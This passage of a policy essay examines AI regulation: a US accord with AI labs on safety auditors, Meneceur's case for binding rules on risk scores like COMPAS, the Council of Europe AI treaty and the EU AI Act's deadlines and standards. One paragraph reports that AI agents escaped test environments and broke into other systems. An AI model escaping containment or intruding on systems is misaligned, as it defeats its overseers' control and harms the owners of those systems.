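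The text originally had no dates. In October the government task force that oversees it told the companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relates. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
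|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

There is no date by which the auditors must finish.

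The accord is fairly relevant because it targets the kind of failure that had just occurred, although it does not list Meneceur's main concerns, discrimination and fair trial, among its risks. Its legitimacy is weaker, because executives and a president agreed to it without a vote in Congress and each company hires its own auditor. Meneceur had also wanted external audits in 2018, but by certified authorities, with published error rates and a judge at the end of the process.

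It is not yet clear whether the accord is effective, because none of its deadlines had passed by early December 2026. Meeting them would be weak evidence, since a company can appoint a team and sign a contract with an auditor without changing anything about its models. It would be much stronger evidence if an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed or withdrew a model because of it. Outsiders could only know this if the auditors published their main findings and described what access they had. A fall in reported incidents would be ambiguous, since a company that stops looking also finds fewer. A missed deadline would also be informative, because it would show whether the White House is prepared to respond. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress used the auditors' findings to write that law, the accord would have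 worked in the way Meneceur, in 2018, hoped soft law would, even if some of the companies had broken their promises.

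## The case for binding rules and the laws that followed

### What Meneceur wanted the law to decide

Meneceur's case for binding rules starts with the choice between kinds of error in a risk score like COMPAS. In 2018 he asked whether private designers should make that choice, and who should decide whether general statistics belong in an individual case at all. He answered, "Certainly the law and the courts".

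Meneceur's reason was democratic, because he feared that digital technology was slowly leading towards a world nobody had consciously chosen, in which government by data competes with the rule of law. He called this a "coup data", a term he borrowed from the lawyers Adrien Basdevant and Jean-Pierre Mignard. The threshold of a risk score determines how many of its mistakes harm defendants and how many harm future victims. A computer scientist can calculate the effects of each threshold, but has no better claim than anyone else to choose one.

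After the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Eric Loomis, the US Supreme Court declined on 26 June 2017 to hear his appeal. Meneceur mentions this as a setback to his view, and it's a fairly serious one. Judges only settle the disputes they agree to hear, so the next defendant with a high score had no clearer rule to rely on. Meneceur's position therefore depends more on legislation than on courts, though he names them together.

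He says less in his articles about why national legislation would not be enough. In 2018 he put international conventions among the strongest instruments, and in 2019 he complained that the applicable frameworks were scattered. His University of Strasbourg CV lists a July 2021 article on the legal frameworks of intergovernmental organisations for regulating AI, so by then he was looking for the answer at that level. The likely argument is that a large market has more bargaining power. A small country that sets strict terms may lose access to the product, while a rule covering a large market can change how a company builds it. The argument is stronger for commercial software than for courts, because France can decide by itself what French judges may use.

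Meneceur's chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* has headings on the Council of Europe's record with digital technology and on its coordination with other organisations, including over a shared definition of AI. These headings suggest he saw room for both a Council of Europe treaty and EU law. The Council has a respectable record in this area, having produced a data protection convention in 1981 and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001, which the United States and Japan later joined.

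Meneceur left much open. His 2018 principles covered only software that learns from court decisions. He didn't settle whether the bodies checking it should be national or European, and because he was proposing ethical principles, he attached no penalties. He also didn't say whether the law should prefer ProPublica's measure of fairness or Northpointe's. The last omission is defensible because he thought legislators should make that choice, but it means a law could follow his plan closely and still not answer the question he started from.

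### Foresight and influence

The Council of Europe's ministers set up the AI committee CAHAI on 11 September 2019, and the European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. Both institutions had therefore begun this work before Meneceur called for binding rules in his May 2020 book, so their later success is weak evidence of his foresight. He deserves slightly more credit for saying in 2018 that conventions and statutes would probably come, because that was eleven months before CAHAI existed. But he worked in Strasbourg, where the Council is based, and the headings of his chapter show that its parliamentary assembly and ministers had worked on algorithms before 2019.

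There is even less evidence that the book influenced either law. Its documented uses are academic, such as Poullet's reference to its list of ethical frameworks, and no known source traces a provision of the treaty or the AI Act to it. If Meneceur affected the treaty, he probably did so through his job.

### The Framework Convention

CAHAI's feasibility study, the Council of Europe's *Etude de faisabilité* (2020), came out in December 2020. In May 2021, ministers decided to give priority to a legal framework, according to a Council of Europe record of the session. CAHAI finished its work with the Council of Europe's *Éléments potentiels d'un cadre juridique sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), a list of possible elements for such a framework. A successor committee, CAI, then drafted the treaty.

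CAI's terms of reference from the Conseil de l'Europe let Japan, Mexico and the United States send representatives without a vote, and let groups such as Human Rights Watch attend as observers. The Americans still had influence because the Europeans wanted them to sign. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

The treaty requires states that join to make sure that AI used by their public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the system's life. They must uphold seven principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and reliability. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. States must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Much of this resembles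 Meneceur's 2018 draft, especially the right to contest, although both drew on the same human rights law.

Each party to the treaty must set up its own independent oversight and report to a conference of all the parties, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a poor report but can't impose fines, and no court or regulator enforces the treaty itself.

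Governments can apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" towards the same end. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists signatures and declarations, records three parties' choices. Norway will apply the principles directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. Within the EU, the treaty's effect on companies therefore depends on what happens to the Act.

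The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security as long as they respect international law. These exceptions mostly don't affect courts, where Meneceur found his examples, and matter more for intelligence services.

The treaty isn't in force. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and would then enter into force at the start of the month following a three-month wait, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a Council of Europe member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen Council of Europe members outside the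 EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified the treaty the next day, it couldn't have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

That is slow, but not unusually so for the Council of Europe. The Budapest Convention also needed five ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force after it opened for signature. The AI treaty had been open for two years and three months by December 2026. If it is still not in force at the end of 2027, it will have been open for three years and three months, well beyond the time the Budapest Convention took.

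### The AI Act

The AI Act is closer to the binding rules Meneceur argued for, because it puts duties on companies and allows authorities to fine them. *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), a guide by the law firm Gide, dates the regulation to 13 June 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and adds separate rules for general-purpose models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Apply from |
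|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring | Ban | February 2025 |
| High risk, listed uses | Tools that help judges apply the law; hiring software | Risk management, data checks, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, in regulated products | AI safety components in medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, generated images | Tell users, mark the content | August 2026, with four more months to mark content from systems already on sale |
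| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |

Uses outside these categories carry almost no new duties.

The EU AI Act would treat Meneceur's examples differently. A tool like DataJust, meant to help judges set compensation, would be high-risk. The same statistics sold to a law firm generally would not be, since the category covers tools for judicial authorities. COMPAS could be either banned or high-risk, because the Act bans predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime but treats other assessments of reoffending as high-risk.

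Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a legal technology site, noted that this date stayed the same even as other deadlines moved.

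The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new deadlines. It moves the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, to the dates in the table. It also widens the authority of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The regulation provides for on-site inspections, fines, and commitments that become binding once a company offers them.

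A first test may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escaped from a laboratory. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on sale. The Framework Convention addresses the problem more directly, since its research exemption ends where testing could interfere with human rights.

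The order in which the rules take effect is awkward for Meneceur's argument. The Commission can now enforce mostly the rules on general-purpose models, which he didn't discuss in 2018. The duties for software used by judges, his main subject, won't apply until more than seven years after his book. Even then, a system already on the market won't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, although the 2024 text gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

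### Standards and companies' own checks

The delay came from the Act's design, which sets requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. Private European bodies write these standards in committees where industry is strongly represented. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. When the standards came late, companies faced duties without the detailed instructions they had been promised. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the national standards body Danish Standards, cites companies' access to the standards as one reason for the postponement. The European Union also cites the late appointment of national authorities.

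Companies will do much of the checking as well. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include courts, policing, hiring and education, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve outside assessors. The maker of a tool for judges will examine its own product and declare that it complies. A company can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even though the use is on the list. It must then document its reasoning and register the system, but it avoids the high-risk duties. For AI inside regulated products, the omnibus confirms that manufacturers may rely on standards instead of an outside assessor where the product's own legislation allows this.

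Critics say this brings back self-regulation, and they are largely right on the question Meneceur cared about most. The Act requires developers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't specify whether a risk score should have equal false positive rates across groups or mean the same thing for every group. If no standard settles this, the company decides. The Act also doesn't require regular external audits by certified authorities, which he wanted in 2018, for the courtroom tools he had in mind.

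Still, a company's check under the AI Act differs from an ethics charter. The company must measure its product against requirements that elected legislators voted on, and keep a file that authorities can demand. A false declaration can lead to a fine or a recall. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so judges can interpret them. How much these differences matter will depend on how many files the authorities examine, and for high-risk systems nobody can know that before 2028.

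Legislators could fix this by choosing the fairness measure themselves for a few uses, such as pre-trial detention, and requiring an outside audit for those uses. That would cost little, because few companies sell such tools. It would also force legislators to say openly which mistakes they would rather the tools make, and they may have avoided it for that reason.

### Objections to binding rules

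European governments worry most about cost. Polytechnique Insights' *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI* describes a fear that Europe will be weaker than other powers if it regulates alone. The omnibus gives this fear some support, since the European Union concedes that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. The omnibus extends several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

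But the text attributes the extra burden to standards and authorities not being ready on time. This suggests poor preparation, which better timing could fix, and does not show that the requirements themselves cost too much. The delay was also part of a wider campaign. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on the EU diplomatic service's site, lists ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence. Nobody has yet measured how the high-risk duties affect innovation, because those duties have never applied.

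Bensoussan (2020), in *Quelle régulation juridique pour l'intelligence artificielle ?*, argues that managing risk and weighing costs against benefits is harder when fundamental rights are at stake, which is a difficulty for the AI Act's method. A manufacturer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone and decide how much to spend on a guard, but it is much less clear how many unfair detentions a more convenient court system is worth. Bensoussan takes this as a reason for more collaborative regulation, along the lines of the ethics initiatives. Meneceur could take it as a reason for fixed legal limits, which in the AI Act are the bans.

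Good evidence supports the complaint that technology outruns law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared. After adopting the Act, they had to amend it to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The usual reply, also found in Polytechnique Insights, is that rules can last if they rest on robust principles. This is true of the duty not to discriminate, which applies to a language model as well as to a questionnaire. But someone has to fill in the details of general principles, and the wait for standards shows how long that can take. The amendment also counts partly in the Act's favour, since legislators were able to add the ban within about two years of adopting the Act.

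Treaties face a different problem, because governments can weaken the text before they sign it. The choice over private companies looks like an example. The United States might not have signed a stricter treaty, but it has not ratified this one, so the Europeans may have compromised for a signature that never becomes binding. The defence of the compromise is that a party can always do more than the minimum, as Norway did, and that campaigners and courts can cite the text. This defence is less convincing because the treaty is not in force.

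Rivalry between states makes a stronger global agreement unlikely. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) describes international AI governance as a reflection of current geopolitical tensions, and had already called national efforts a regulatory cacophony (Ifri, 2024). China has not signed the Framework Convention. A government has less reason to accept a rule it expects its rivals to ignore, particularly for military AI, which both the treaty and the AI Act leave out.

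The objection is much weaker for the uses Meneceur wrote about. A country does not fall behind its rivals because its courts refuse to use unaudited risk scores, and the EU can regulate such scores in its own courts whatever China or the United States decides.
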